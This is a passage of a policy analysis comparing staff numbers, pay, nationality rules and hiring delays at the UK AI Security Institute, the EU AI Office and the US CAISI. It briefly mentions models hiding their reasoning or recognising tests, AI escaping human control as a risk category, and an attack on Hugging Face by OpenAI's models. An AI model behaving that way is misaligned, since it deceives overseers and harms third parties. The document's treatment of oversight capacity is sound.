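It is less clear how many people in the AI Safety unit are technical staff. Virkkunen said a majority had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but she may have meant the whole Office rather than the unit. If she meant the unit, at least 20 of its members could be technical. That is consistent with Transformer's report that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the whole Office in two rounds during 2024. But some people with technical backgrounds may draft guidance instead of evaluating models, so their number is an upper limit on the number of evaluators.

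Headcounts also don't show whether senior posts are filled. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, two posts that the Centre for Future Generations had called crucial in 2024. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office. They are not its staff, and counting them in the safety unit would more than double the unit's apparent size.

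### CAISI

No current headcount for the American centre is public. The centre's careers page, which NIST last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams that NIST describes as small. They cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. NIST marked all six as not hiring.

This includes the Frontier Assessment team, which works with companies on pre-deployment evaluations and builds the infrastructure for quick tests. If companies start submitting models 30 days before release, as the June executive order envisages, most of the extra work will fall on that team. The notices may mean that the teams are full, or that they lack the money or permission to hire. The Applied Systems team still takes part in a National Academies research associateship programme, but the associates are temporary.

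The centre was recruiting earlier in the year. NIST was advertising for an AI research scientist around January, and in March the centre invited AI experts to express interest in working there as its work expanded, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

CAISI's budget gives a rough idea of its staff size. The Star reported in May that it would receive about $10 million this year. AISI's budget of £66 million a year for 250 staff comes to £264,000 (about $350,000) a head, including computing and grants to outside researchers. At that rate, $10 million would support fewer than 30 people at CAISI, or about five per team. At $250,000 a head, it would support 40. Both estimates will be too low if NIST pays some of the staff from its general budget, and an actual count should replace them when one is available.

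In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish it in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At AISI's spending per head, that would pay for about 285 people, slightly more than AISI had in 2025.

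### The counts in one place

| Date | Body | Total staff | Narrower count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AISI | Over 150 | Not given | Voss |
| August 2025 | AISI | About 250 | About 90 technical staff | Transformer |
| May 2026 | AISI | Not given | Roughly 100 "employees", probably technical staff | The Star |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | Not given | Over 100 technical staff | AI Security Institute |
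| May 2024 | AI Office | Over 140 (planned for June 2024) | Not given | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | AI Office | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | AI Office | Over 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | AI Office | Over 140 | Over 40 in the AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | AI Office | Not given | 36 in the AI Safety unit | Stan |
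| 30 July 2026 | AI Office | 145 | 38 in the AI Safety unit, 34 in regulation and compliance | Soares |
| September 2026 | AI Office | Not given | About 40 in the AI Safety unit | Uuk |
| September 2026 | CAISI | Not given (perhaps 30 to 40, estimated from its budget) | Six small teams, none hiring | NIST |

AISI has 100 or more technical staff, while the AI Safety unit has 20 to 38 people who may be technical. These figures don't allow a better comparison, but they suggest that AISI has roughly three to five times as many technical staff. However, only the AI Office can compel a company to cooperate.

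Comparisons with industry are harder because companies rarely publish numbers that separate people who test models from people who train them to behave well or who remove abusive users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams that work on safety controls. Even an exact count would understate a company's advantage, because its testers can get help from the engineers who built the model and can start work before it is finished. Outside evaluators such as METR have a different advantage over a government body of the same size, because they can concentrate on one or two kinds of risk and don't have to answer parliamentary questions or prepare a case for court.

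### The targets that critics propose

In December 2024 Voss called for the AI Office to have over 200 staff across its regulation and compliance unit and its AI safety unit by the end of 2025. He noted that the Commission had promised a year earlier to add 80 staff for the AI Act, and that Virkkunen had promised a team of 200 to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He thought the AI rules deserved the same ambition. Most of the new staff would work on the most advanced models, which in his view required expertise in every systemic risk and in markets and law.

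Voss also argued that Britain alone had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. He divided AISI's total staff of 150 by the 30 people at the AI Office who worked on the Act. Dividing AISI's total by the Office's total gives less than two. His choice is defensible, since all of AISI worked on advanced AI and much of the Office did not, but the British total included many non-technical staff. The target of 200 is based on a comparison with another law and includes no estimate of the work involved. In July 2026 the two units together had 72 people. Filling all 38 proposed posts would bring them to at most 110.

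More recently, eight safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article published on 8 September. The article compares this target with the 36 people in the safety unit. The target presumably covers that unit or a similar group of enforcement staff, because the whole Office already had 145 people and would have needed only 15 more.

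AI Founders argued that with 36 officials, the EU would enforce its rules selectively and in response to complaints, and that systematic enforcement would become possible once the team reached about half the requested size. But it exaggerated the shortage by describing the 36 as regulating the whole European AI sector. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, and the AI Office also has a compliance unit.

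The letter asking for 160 may be the one that researchers and members of the European Parliament addressed to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in July. CERNAI, a University of Pavia centre whose director signed the July letter, said the other signatories included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. But CERNAI and Soares both described the July letter as a call to use the new enforcement powers, and neither mentioned a staffing target.

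In November another group, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, wrote to the EU's national leaders, asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report about their computing use and evaluation results. They asked for this because the most demanding duties under the Act rely on the companies' own declarations, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This capacity is harder to measure than headcount, but it is closer to what the Office needs.

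These targets can be compared with the estimate that a credible team needs at least eight people for one risk area and five more for each further area. The European Commission lists five kinds of systemic risk: incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and harm to fundamental rights. Covering all five would take 28 people. To test three models at once, the Office would also need two more pairs of research engineers in each area, because elicitation has to start over for each model. That adds 20 people, for a total of 48.

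If only 20 people in the AI Safety unit are technical, they could cover three of the five areas at the minimum level, with two people left for everything else. A unit of about 80 could test three models at once and still have some 30 people for documents, incidents and investigations, so AI Founders' threshold for systematic enforcement looks reasonable. A target of 160 is well beyond what testing requires, but it makes sense if the unit will also do its own research, keep spare staff to cover departures and follow many companies closely.

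However, the law does not require the Office to test every model, and Touzet argued that it should concentrate its limited resources on the few companies with the most capable models. Its 38 people and some outside help may be enough for such selective enforcement, provided that two serious cases don't arise at the same time.

Critics do not blame staff numbers alone. Voss renewed his criticism in the autumn of 2026, saying that enforcement was not at the level he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field, according to Uuk, who leads EU policy work at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. Uuk also summarised a New York Times investigation, which found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. The investigation also found a legal obstacle in the summer's most prominent case, the attack on Hugging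 Face by OpenAI's models. The Act generally exempts testing before release, and a larger unit would not have removed that exemption.

To reach the higher targets, the Office would also have to hire faster than it has so far. Between December 2024 and July 2026 it grew by about 60 people, or three a month across all its units. To get from 38 people to 160 by the start of 2030, the AI Safety unit would have to grow by three a month on its own, in addition to replacing everyone who leaves.

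## The pay gap between government and AI companies

To grow, all three bodies have to persuade specialists to accept far less than an AI company would pay them. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that technical workers at the top companies could easily earn seven-figure dollar packages, and that some packages were worth hundreds of millions. The highest salary AISI normally offers a researcher is £145,000, or about $196,000 at $1.35 to the pound.

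### AISI's allowance

A British civil servant's salary depends mainly on grade, and the grades that suit a working researcher pay well under £100,000. The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps the base salary for the grade and adds a technical talent allowance to bring total pay to a level it considers right for the person's experience. The allowance is a normal part of each month's pay, according to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. AISI also keeps these posts outside the pay framework that the government uses for its other digital and data specialists, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

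Most offers in early 2026 came to between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for its misuse red team, which attacks models' safeguards. The totals have not changed since 2025, but the split between base salary and allowance has. The table shows the base salary in three sets of advertisements. The latest, the institute's *Misuse Red Team*, closed on 30 September 2026.

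| Level | Total salary, 2025 to September 2026 | Base, 2025 and early 2026 | Base, June 2026 | Base, September 2026 | Allowance, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £37,150 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £44,195 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £58,040 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £71,525 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
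| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £71,525 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

When civil service base pay rises, AISI cuts the allowance by the same amount. At Level 7, base pay rose by 8.5% between the 2025 and September 2026 advertisements, but a new recruit's total salary did not rise. At 3% inflation, a salary fixed at £145,000 loses about £4,200 in buying power in a year. Existing staff may have had rises that the advertisements don't show, but the real value of AISI's offer to new recruits is slowly falling, while company pay has presumably kept rising.

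Many recruits also start well below the top of the pay scale. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on its Model Transparency team, which studies whether models hide their reasoning or recognise tests. The advert listed every salary level, but the institute expected to hire at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for an exceptional candidate. A good researcher could therefore expect £85,000 to £95,000.

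AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary only, but a DSIT listing for a research scientist calculated it on the full £85,000 salary, giving £24,624. On the Level 4 base at the time, it would have been about £12,300. The base-only calculation is safer to use because it appears consistently in AISI's advertisements and on its careers page.

The pay ladder does not cover the most senior staff. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) offered £230,000 to £240,000 for a scientific leader in its *Chief Research Officer* listing. That is a high salary for the British government, which evidently accepted that it could not fill the post on ordinary terms.

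### Fixed grades in Brussels and Washington

The AI Office has no comparable allowance. It hires on the EU's standard grades, and Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in its job postings in autumn 2025. These salaries are worth more than they look because EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. If deductions took 20% of the top salary, the employee would keep about £71,000. An AISI researcher would need a salary of around £107,000 to keep as much, so the Office's best-paid advertised posts roughly match AISI's Level 5 in take-home pay.

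Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector in any EU country but could not compete for AI experts. András Baneth, a consultant who advises on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave little room to attract people from companies. The Commission cannot copy the British allowance on its own, because its pay rules are in the EU's Staff Regulations, which only the Parliament and the member states can amend. The Office also started with less money than AISI, with €46.5 million against £100 million, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

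CAISI's staff come under federal pay law. Most US civil servants are paid on the General Schedule, a table of 15 grades with a legal ceiling of $197,200 in 2026. That is about £146,000, almost the same as AISI's Level 7. NIST has long run its own system of broad pay bands, which lets managers start strong candidates higher and raise salaries faster, but its ordinary scientific posts have the same ceiling.

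Agencies can sometimes pay more. They can offer a recruitment or retention bonus, normally up to 25% of salary for each year the person agrees to stay, and the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, can approve a higher salary for a post it considers critical. Either way, total pay is normally capped at $253,100 a year. A scientist at the salary ceiling with a full bonus would get $246,500, or about £183,000, which is more than AISI pays anyone on its ladder. CAISI can therefore legally pay more than its reputation suggests, and its budget is probably the tighter limit. Forty people on $246,500 would cost nearly $10 million, which is CAISI's entire budget this year.

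Congress may loosen that limit. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate decision. More funding would let CAISI pay more bonuses, but it would not raise the ceilings.

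### Why shares account for most of the gap

AI companies usually pay a salary and shares, and sometimes a cash bonus. The seven-figure packages that Transformer described include all three. They go to technical workers in general, many of whom train models and do no testing, so evaluators may well earn less.

Salaries at AI companies are much closer to public pay than whole packages are. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 plus equity. The salary comes to about £411,000, less than twice what AISI offered its chief research officer six months later. The job was also one of the most senior safety roles in the industry, so a less senior researcher would expect a smaller salary. If company salaries are about twice public ones and whole packages are at least five times as large, most of the gap must come from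 shares.

Shares can also rise in value without the employee negotiating a pay rise. A company typically grants a fixed number of shares, which the employee receives in instalments over about four years. Suppose a grant is worth £2 million when the employee joins, or £500,000 a year. If the company's value doubles during the first year, each remaining instalment is worth £1 million. A government department has no shares to give, and AISI's allowance shrinks as base salary rises.

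Shares in AI companies are a risky form of pay. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, staff can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale, and the value can fall. A candidate who distrusts AI companies' valuations may reasonably value the shares at half their stated worth or less.

Outside evaluators can offer higher salaries than government but can still lose people to the developers over equity. METR is a non-profit and, like government, has no shares to offer, but its managers don't have to follow public pay grades and can set salaries at whatever their donors will support. An evaluator organised as a company can offer shares, though shares in a small testing firm are less likely to pay off than shares in a frontier developer.

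Public research institutes without an allowance pay less. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for an offensive security engineer on a two-year contract. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has advertised for a comparable specialist at £85,000 to £135,000 in *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI*. Somebody leaving a university or the Turing Institute for AISI could double their pay. The pay gap that worries governments mainly affects people who already work at AI companies or could easily get a job at one.

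### One package compared in full

In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised for a research lead, at up to Level 7, to track progress in frontier AI. The top package was £164,923, made up of a £68,770 base salary, a £76,230 allowance and a £19,923 pension contribution.

The company package in the table is an assumption. The £740,000 total is about $1 million, the bottom of the seven-figure range. The split between £240,000 in salary and £500,000 in shares is a guess at what a developer might pay a researcher of the same seniority in London, and the salary is well below the one advertised for OpenAI's head of preparedness. The tax figures use the income tax and National Insurance rates for England in 2026–27, treat the shares as income in the year the employee receives them, and leave out the employee's own pension contributions.

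| | AISI, Level 7 | AI company (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £145,000 | £240,000 |
| Shares received in the year | None | £500,000 |
| Total before tax | £145,000 | £740,000 |
| Income tax | £51,453 | £319,203 |
| National Insurance | £4,911 | £16,811 |
| Total after tax | £88,636 | £403,986 |

The company pays 5.1 times as much as AISI before tax and 4.6 times as much after tax. Tax narrows the ratio only slightly because both people pay high rates on most of their income. The researcher at AISI gives up about £315,000 a year after tax. Shares make up £500,000, or 84%, of the £595,000 difference before tax.

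The result depends heavily on the shares' eventual value. If their value halves, the company still pays 3.4 times as much before tax. If they become worthless, the ratio falls to 1.7, a difference that many people accept for a job they prefer.

AISI's pension is better than most private ones, but it does little to close the pay gap. Under the main civil service scheme, each year of service adds 2.32% of that year's pensionable pay to a member's annual pension. A year at AISI on the 2025 base salary would therefore add about £1,600 a year, rising with inflation. That is valuable to someone who stays for decades but much less so to a researcher who plans to spend two years in government.

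By September 2026, AISI's base salary had risen to £74,605 and the allowance had fallen to £70,395, leaving their total unchanged from 2025 at £145,000. The higher base raised the pension contribution by about £1,700, to about £21,600, which brought the whole package to about £166,600.

### What draws people to government anyway

The pay gap has not stopped AISI from hiring technical staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to join it, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list bringing top technical people into government among AISI's achievements, and note that it paid them less than companies do. The AI Office pays even less than AISI, but it hired Simon Möller from Google for its safety unit.

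People have moved in both directions between AISI and the AI Office, which pays less. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office, but Transformer found at least two people who made the opposite move in 2025, as the pay difference would predict. The known cases are too few to show much about how pay influences these moves.

In its job advertisements, AISI promises benefits that companies cannot easily match, including direct influence on how governments deal with AI, colleagues from national security, and freedom to pursue research without product pressure. The most distinctive benefit may be access to models. An engineer at OpenAI can study OpenAI's unreleased models in depth, but AISI's staff can compare several developers' models before release. Its Model Transparency team can also read reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, from more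 than one company's models. A researcher who wants to know whether a safety problem affects all frontier models or just one company's has good scientific reasons to choose AISI.

Those who came describe similar motives. On AISI's careers page, Irving calls doing technical work alongside policy experts and civil servants extremely motivating, and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, describes AISI as the place where one can have a real effect. These are recruiting testimonials, so they are unlikely to include doubts, and the page now lists both men as former leaders of the institute. Still, wanting influence over policy is a plausible reason to join, and some people have gained more of it than most researchers at a company of thousands can expect. By July 2026 Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September she also became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's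 AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Recruiters also credit the hiring process. In the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), Leung attributed AISI's success in competing for sought-after specialists to a procedure worked out with the Commission, which regulates civil service appointments. She did not mention pay, but the article was about procedure and the Commission has no role in setting pay.

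All this evidence comes from people who accepted jobs. Data on the share of candidates who turn AISI down, their reasons and the jobs they take instead would be better evidence, but neither AISI's recruitment pages nor the Commission's account includes such data or any survey of staff. AISI's record therefore shows that some people join despite the pay gap, but not how many people the gap keeps out or how good they are.

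A government evaluator needs to hire only a small share of the people with the right skills. Suppose 2,000 people in the world could do the work and 5% of them would take a large pay cut to do it for a government, which is enough for a team of 100. But if only 100 people know how a frontier developer trains its newest models, the same 5% is five people, and every government and outside evaluator would want to hire them. The pay gap therefore matters more for hiring elicitation specialists, who judge whether a low score reflects a model's real limits, than for hiring good general researchers.

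The effect of the pay gap also depends on a person's finances. Someone who has spent four years at a successful AI company may already have enough money from shares to afford to take a government salary. A 27-year-old with student debts and an offer from the same company would be giving up the chance to build up those savings. If so, governments should find it easier to attract people late in their company careers than early, though they would have to recruit them between jobs.

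### Raising public pay

The argument for paying more begins with the small number of people involved. About half of AISI's roughly 200 staff are technical, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* listing of June 2026. (AISI gave a total about 50 higher in August 2025, so it has either shrunk or changed how it counts staff.) If 100 evaluators earn an average of £105,000, the middle of the pay scale, doubling their pay would cost another £10.5 million a year. Employer's National Insurance at 15% would add about £1.6 million, bringing the total to £12.1 million, or 18% of AISI's £66 million budget. Paying the rise as pensionable base salary would cost £3 million more.

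AISI could afford this, but it would have to cut computing, grants or posts unless ministers added money. The same £12.1 million would pay for 100 more evaluators on present terms, at about £120,000 each including National Insurance but excluding pensions, desks and computing. Doubling pay makes sense only if AISI is short of people it cannot attract at any advertised level, rather than short of posts.

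Doubling salaries would not close the gap either. An average of £210,000 would be below the assumed company salary of £240,000 and 28% of the assumed £740,000 package. Raising average pay for 100 people from £105,000 to £740,000 would cost £73 million a year with National Insurance, more than AISI's entire budget. Companies could also raise their offers to the people they most wanted to keep, and the £12 million cost of doubling 100 salaries is a small sum to them. A government cannot outbid frontier developers, but it can reduce the pay people give up to work in public service.

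The other objection is fairness within the civil service, and AISI's current pay arrangements already show why. A Level 7 researcher earns £70,395 more than a colleague on the same base salary without the allowance. Non-technical staff do not get the allowance, although testing depends on some of them, such as those who negotiate access to models. AISI describes its chief research officer and its director as equal co-leaders, but in June 2026 it offered the director £100,000 to £162,500, at least £67,500 less than the chief research officer.

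The chief research officer also outearns more senior officials. In February 2026 DSIT offered up to £174,000 for a director general to run all its work on AI and emerging technology (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). In July the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for an official to spread the use of AI across departments (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). Doubling the pay ladder would put every Level 7 researcher on £290,000, more than any of these posts pays. Managers in cyber defence, medicine and tax, who also lose specialists to industry, would ask why their staff did not deserve the same.

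That objection is a serious one, but Whitehall gave up the principle of equal pay within a grade when it approved the allowance, so the remaining question is how large the exceptions should be and who should get them. The case for higher pay is strongest for the few people whose loss would make AISI's results unreliable. Raising ten senior elicitation specialists from £145,000 to £295,000 would cost about £1.7 million a year, or 2.6% of the budget. Their salaries would then exceed the assumed company salary, so they would give up only the shares by staying.

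A targeted rise would divide the institute more sharply than a general one, with perhaps ten people earning twice as much as colleagues who do nearly the same work. AISI would have to define the posts by skill, publish the criteria, and review them as the market changed. It could begin cheaply by letting total pay rise when base pay does. Between 2025 and September 2026, that would have added £5,835 to a Level 7 salary. If 100 people had received the same increase, it would have cost about £670,000 a year, including National Insurance.

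## Nationality rules, security vetting and slow hiring

Candidates who accept the pay still have to get through the hiring process, and each government's rules exclude some of them before anyone assesses their skills. For example, a machine learning engineer with Spanish citizenship who has lived in London for three years can apply to test frontier models at both AISI and the AI Office. CAISI could not normally employ her, so the American case below follows a US citizen with the same experience.

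### Applying to the AI Office

The Commission's first call for technology specialists ran from 7 to 27 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). Applicants needed EU citizenship, thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory command of another. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, they also needed at least a year of technical experience and a master's degree in a relevant subject, which would have excluded self-taught hackers without one.

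The engineer would have filled in two forms. One put her in the database of the European Personnel Selection Office, which handles recruitment for the EU institutions. With the other, she told the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office, that she was interested. Then she had to wait for a vacancy. When one arose, officials searched the database for the best matches and could invite them to an interview and to a computer-based multiple-choice test that contract staff of all kinds must pass. Passing did not guarantee an offer.

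The Commission planned interviews from late spring to autumn, and Euronews (2024) reported that recruits might start that autumn. Even on schedule, they would have started about six months after the application deadline. Hiring for at least some posts fell behind schedule. On 12 December, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described the March calls as still "undergoing recruitment". The Commission hired 27 technology specialists through the March calls and a second round in July. Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

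The latest call closed on 8 September 2026. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings in 2027, probably the same posts as the 38 proposed in the Commission's budget. A successful applicant would therefore start between four and 16 months after the deadline, on a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to a total of six years. The 40 posts include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so fewer than 40 would be evaluators. The Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment if it does not get the funding.

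### Applying to AISI

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does this through a procedure it agreed with the Civil Service Commission. Applicants submit a CV and a short statement. For a post on the misuse red team that closed on 30 September 2026, AISI listed six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. Candidates might face all or only some of them. The advertisement listed experience only as examples and did not require a degree.

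AISI then runs a criminal record check and the government's baseline security check, and cannot appoint anyone who has not passed both. A recruit from abroad also needs a visa, which AISI can sponsor. AISI does not publish how long the process takes, so outsiders cannot compare its speed directly with the Commission's. AISI tests applicants for a particular team on work like the job, while the Commission's compulsory test is general and only the interview covers specialist skill.

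### Applying to CAISI

In December 2025 CAISI invited experts to register their interest through a short form, which was not a job application. It named three ways of working with it: federal employment, guest research and collaboration through non-profit organisations. An American engineer who wants a federal job normally has to wait for a public notice and apply. Personnel officers then check and rank the applications, the manager chooses from a shortlist, and the engineer must pass a background investigation. Across the federal government, hiring has recently taken about 100 days on average, from the decision to fill a post to the new employee's first day.

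Agencies can shorten the process by using direct-hire authority. They must still publish a notice, but can skip ranking applicants and giving preference to military veterans. The Office of Personnel Management approved direct hiring for several kinds of AI specialist in December 2023. Direct hiring does not remove the background investigation, and it does not help when an agency is not allowed to fill a post or has no openings. A general freeze on federal hiring ran from January to October 2025, with exceptions for areas such as national security. All six of CAISI's teams were closed to applicants in September 2026.

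### Who cannot apply

The three bodies have different nationality rules. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles. For example, Xander Davies, an American who now co-leads its misuse red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, The Star reported. AISI's non-technical roles follow the ordinary civil service rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens, people with settled status and some others.

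Security vetting further limits who can be hired. A Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance, the two lower levels, usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to the most secret material, usually requires ten. Only some posts need any of these levels, but the red team advertisement stated a strong preference for people eligible for the lowest level. A specialist arriving from California can therefore start testing safeguards quickly, but may wait years to see intelligence about the attackers that the tests are meant to imitate.

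In the United States, a 1976 executive order reserves most permanent civil service jobs for citizens, and an agency may appoint a foreigner only if it can find no qualified American. Spending laws also stop agencies from paying most non-citizens who work on the US mainland, though they exempt some groups, such as permanent residents seeking citizenship. Access to classified information requires citizenship except in rare cases. CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations, so some of its staff may not need clearance. But many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, and CAISI usually cannot hire them as ordinary employees.

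The AI Office's job advertisements require EU citizenship. The law is slightly more flexible. After criticism in 2023 over a different appointment, the Commission said that EU institutions could employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions when the service needed them.

| Applicant | AISI technical post without clearance | AISI post with Developed Vetting | AI Office | CAISI permanent post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
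| Spanish engineer, three years in London | Yes, with a visa | Usually not yet | Yes | No, with rare exceptions |
| American engineer living in California | Yes, with a visa | Usually not for ten years | No, with rare exceptions | Yes |
| British engineer who has always lived in the UK | Yes | Yes | No, with rare exceptions | No, with rare exceptions |
| Indian researcher finishing a doctorate in Paris | Yes, with a visa | Usually not for ten years | No, with rare exceptions | No, with rare exceptions |

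The Commission also tries to balance its staff among the 27 member states. In a call for a different department, the European Commission (2025) listed 15 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but said it would recruit strictly on merit and reserve no posts for any nationality. The European Commission (2025) attached a similar footnote to a call for an administrative assistant in the AI Safety unit. András Baneth, the EU staffing consultant, doubted that any binding rule existed and suspected an unstated political wish. Transformer reported that pressure for balance had slowed the Office's hiring. The size of the delay is hard to determine, since no public record shows a qualified candidate losing a post over nationality.

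### The two vacancies at the top of the AI Office

When the AI Office opened in June 2024, it had neither a head for its AI Safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that no announcements were expected before the summer. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, would lead the unit, but he was not appointed. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the job went to Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, 18 months after the Office opened.

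The adviser's post took longer to fill. The Commission first looked among its own officials. Around September 2024, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, criticised this approach, arguing that the EU institutions almost certainly employed no highly qualified AI scientist and that the Office would struggle to attract good scientists without one in charge. The UK and US institutes had already hired researchers from leading companies. If the Commission's rules excluded external experts, as some people suspected, the Centre thought the Office might have to limit itself to regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new institution.

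The Commission does not seem to have replied to the Centre publicly, but the internal search failed much as the Centre had predicted. In October the Commission opened the post to outsiders because it had found no suitable official, according to Bertuzzi's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* (2024). The European Commission's notice, *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ran from 15 November to 13 December. It required EU citizenship and at least 15 years of professional experience, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). The experience requirement would exclude most of the people who built today's language models, many of whom are in their twenties or thirties.

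The European Commission's post of lead scientific advisor on AI was still empty five months after the application deadline, although dozens of people had applied (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). The Commission said it would prefer a European, and it had reason to be cautious about using its power to hire foreigners. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and others.

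The Commission finally chose Alessandro Abate, an Italian who is professor of verification and control at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* dates the appointment only to the start of the Act's enforcement. The Commission had named Abate to its outside Scientific Panel in June 2026, so he probably became adviser that summer, two years after the Office opened and about 18 months after applications closed. He researches mathematical guarantees about how uncertain systems behave, which is relevant to safety but a different skill from drawing out what a language model can do. The Centre had asked for an external scientist and got one, but he arrived too late to shape the Office's first two years of hiring.

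Like Brussels, London and Washington have had gaps in senior posts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an interim director in May 2026 and was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director in October. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no leader.

### Why AISI grew faster

AISI built a technical staff of about 90 in a little over two years from the launch of the taskforce it grew out of, a net gain of between three and four people a month. The AI Safety unit reached 38 staff in total in its first 25 months, or about one and a half a month. Six differences between the two bodies could explain the gap, and most of them affect the same candidates at the same time.

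Pay flexibility, the explanation people mention most, surely matters for senior researchers, since AISI can top up their salaries and the Office cannot. But AISI's non-technical staff, who numbered about 160 by August 2025, got no technical allowance, and AISI hired them faster than its researchers. Something besides pay must have helped. The comparison is imperfect, because elicitation specialists are harder to find than lawyers and policy officers, many of whom may have transferred from elsewhere in Whitehall.

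Nationality rules shrink the Office's pool of candidates, but by less than one would expect from population figures. The EU has more than six times as many people as the UK, and a French researcher in London or San Francisco can still apply to Brussels. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that few Europeans have the right expertise and that many of them leave for better pay in the United States. If AISI published how many of its technical staff were neither British nor EU citizens, the rule's effect would be easy to estimate. If a third were, the EU's rule would have excluded about 30 of AISI's 90 technical staff. The remaining 60 would still be about one and a half times the size of the whole AI Safety unit.

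Location adds to the hiring problem caused by the nationality rule. Pal said that European experts who stay in Europe tend to choose AI hubs such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. The Spanish engineer could join AISI without moving, while the AI Office would require her to live in Belgium. CAISI has offices in San Francisco and Washington, which suggests that its managers think location matters. The Commission has research sites in Italy, Spain and other countries, so it could in principle put evaluators outside Brussels too. It has not tried this with the AI Safety unit, and it is not known how many people would apply if it did.

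AISI also started with about two and a half times as much money, £100 million against €46.5 million for the AI Office. But lack of money does not explain the Office's slow growth in its first two years well. In May 2024 the Office still had to recruit some 80 of its planned 140 staff (Kroet, 2024), and doing so took about two years. The plan probably came with funding for the posts, in which case the delay was in filling them. Both leadership posts already existed, yet one stayed empty for 18 months and the other for about two years. Money matters more now, because the next 40 posts depend on the 2027 budget. Lack of money also seems to be holding back CAISI, despite its special hiring powers and San Francisco office.

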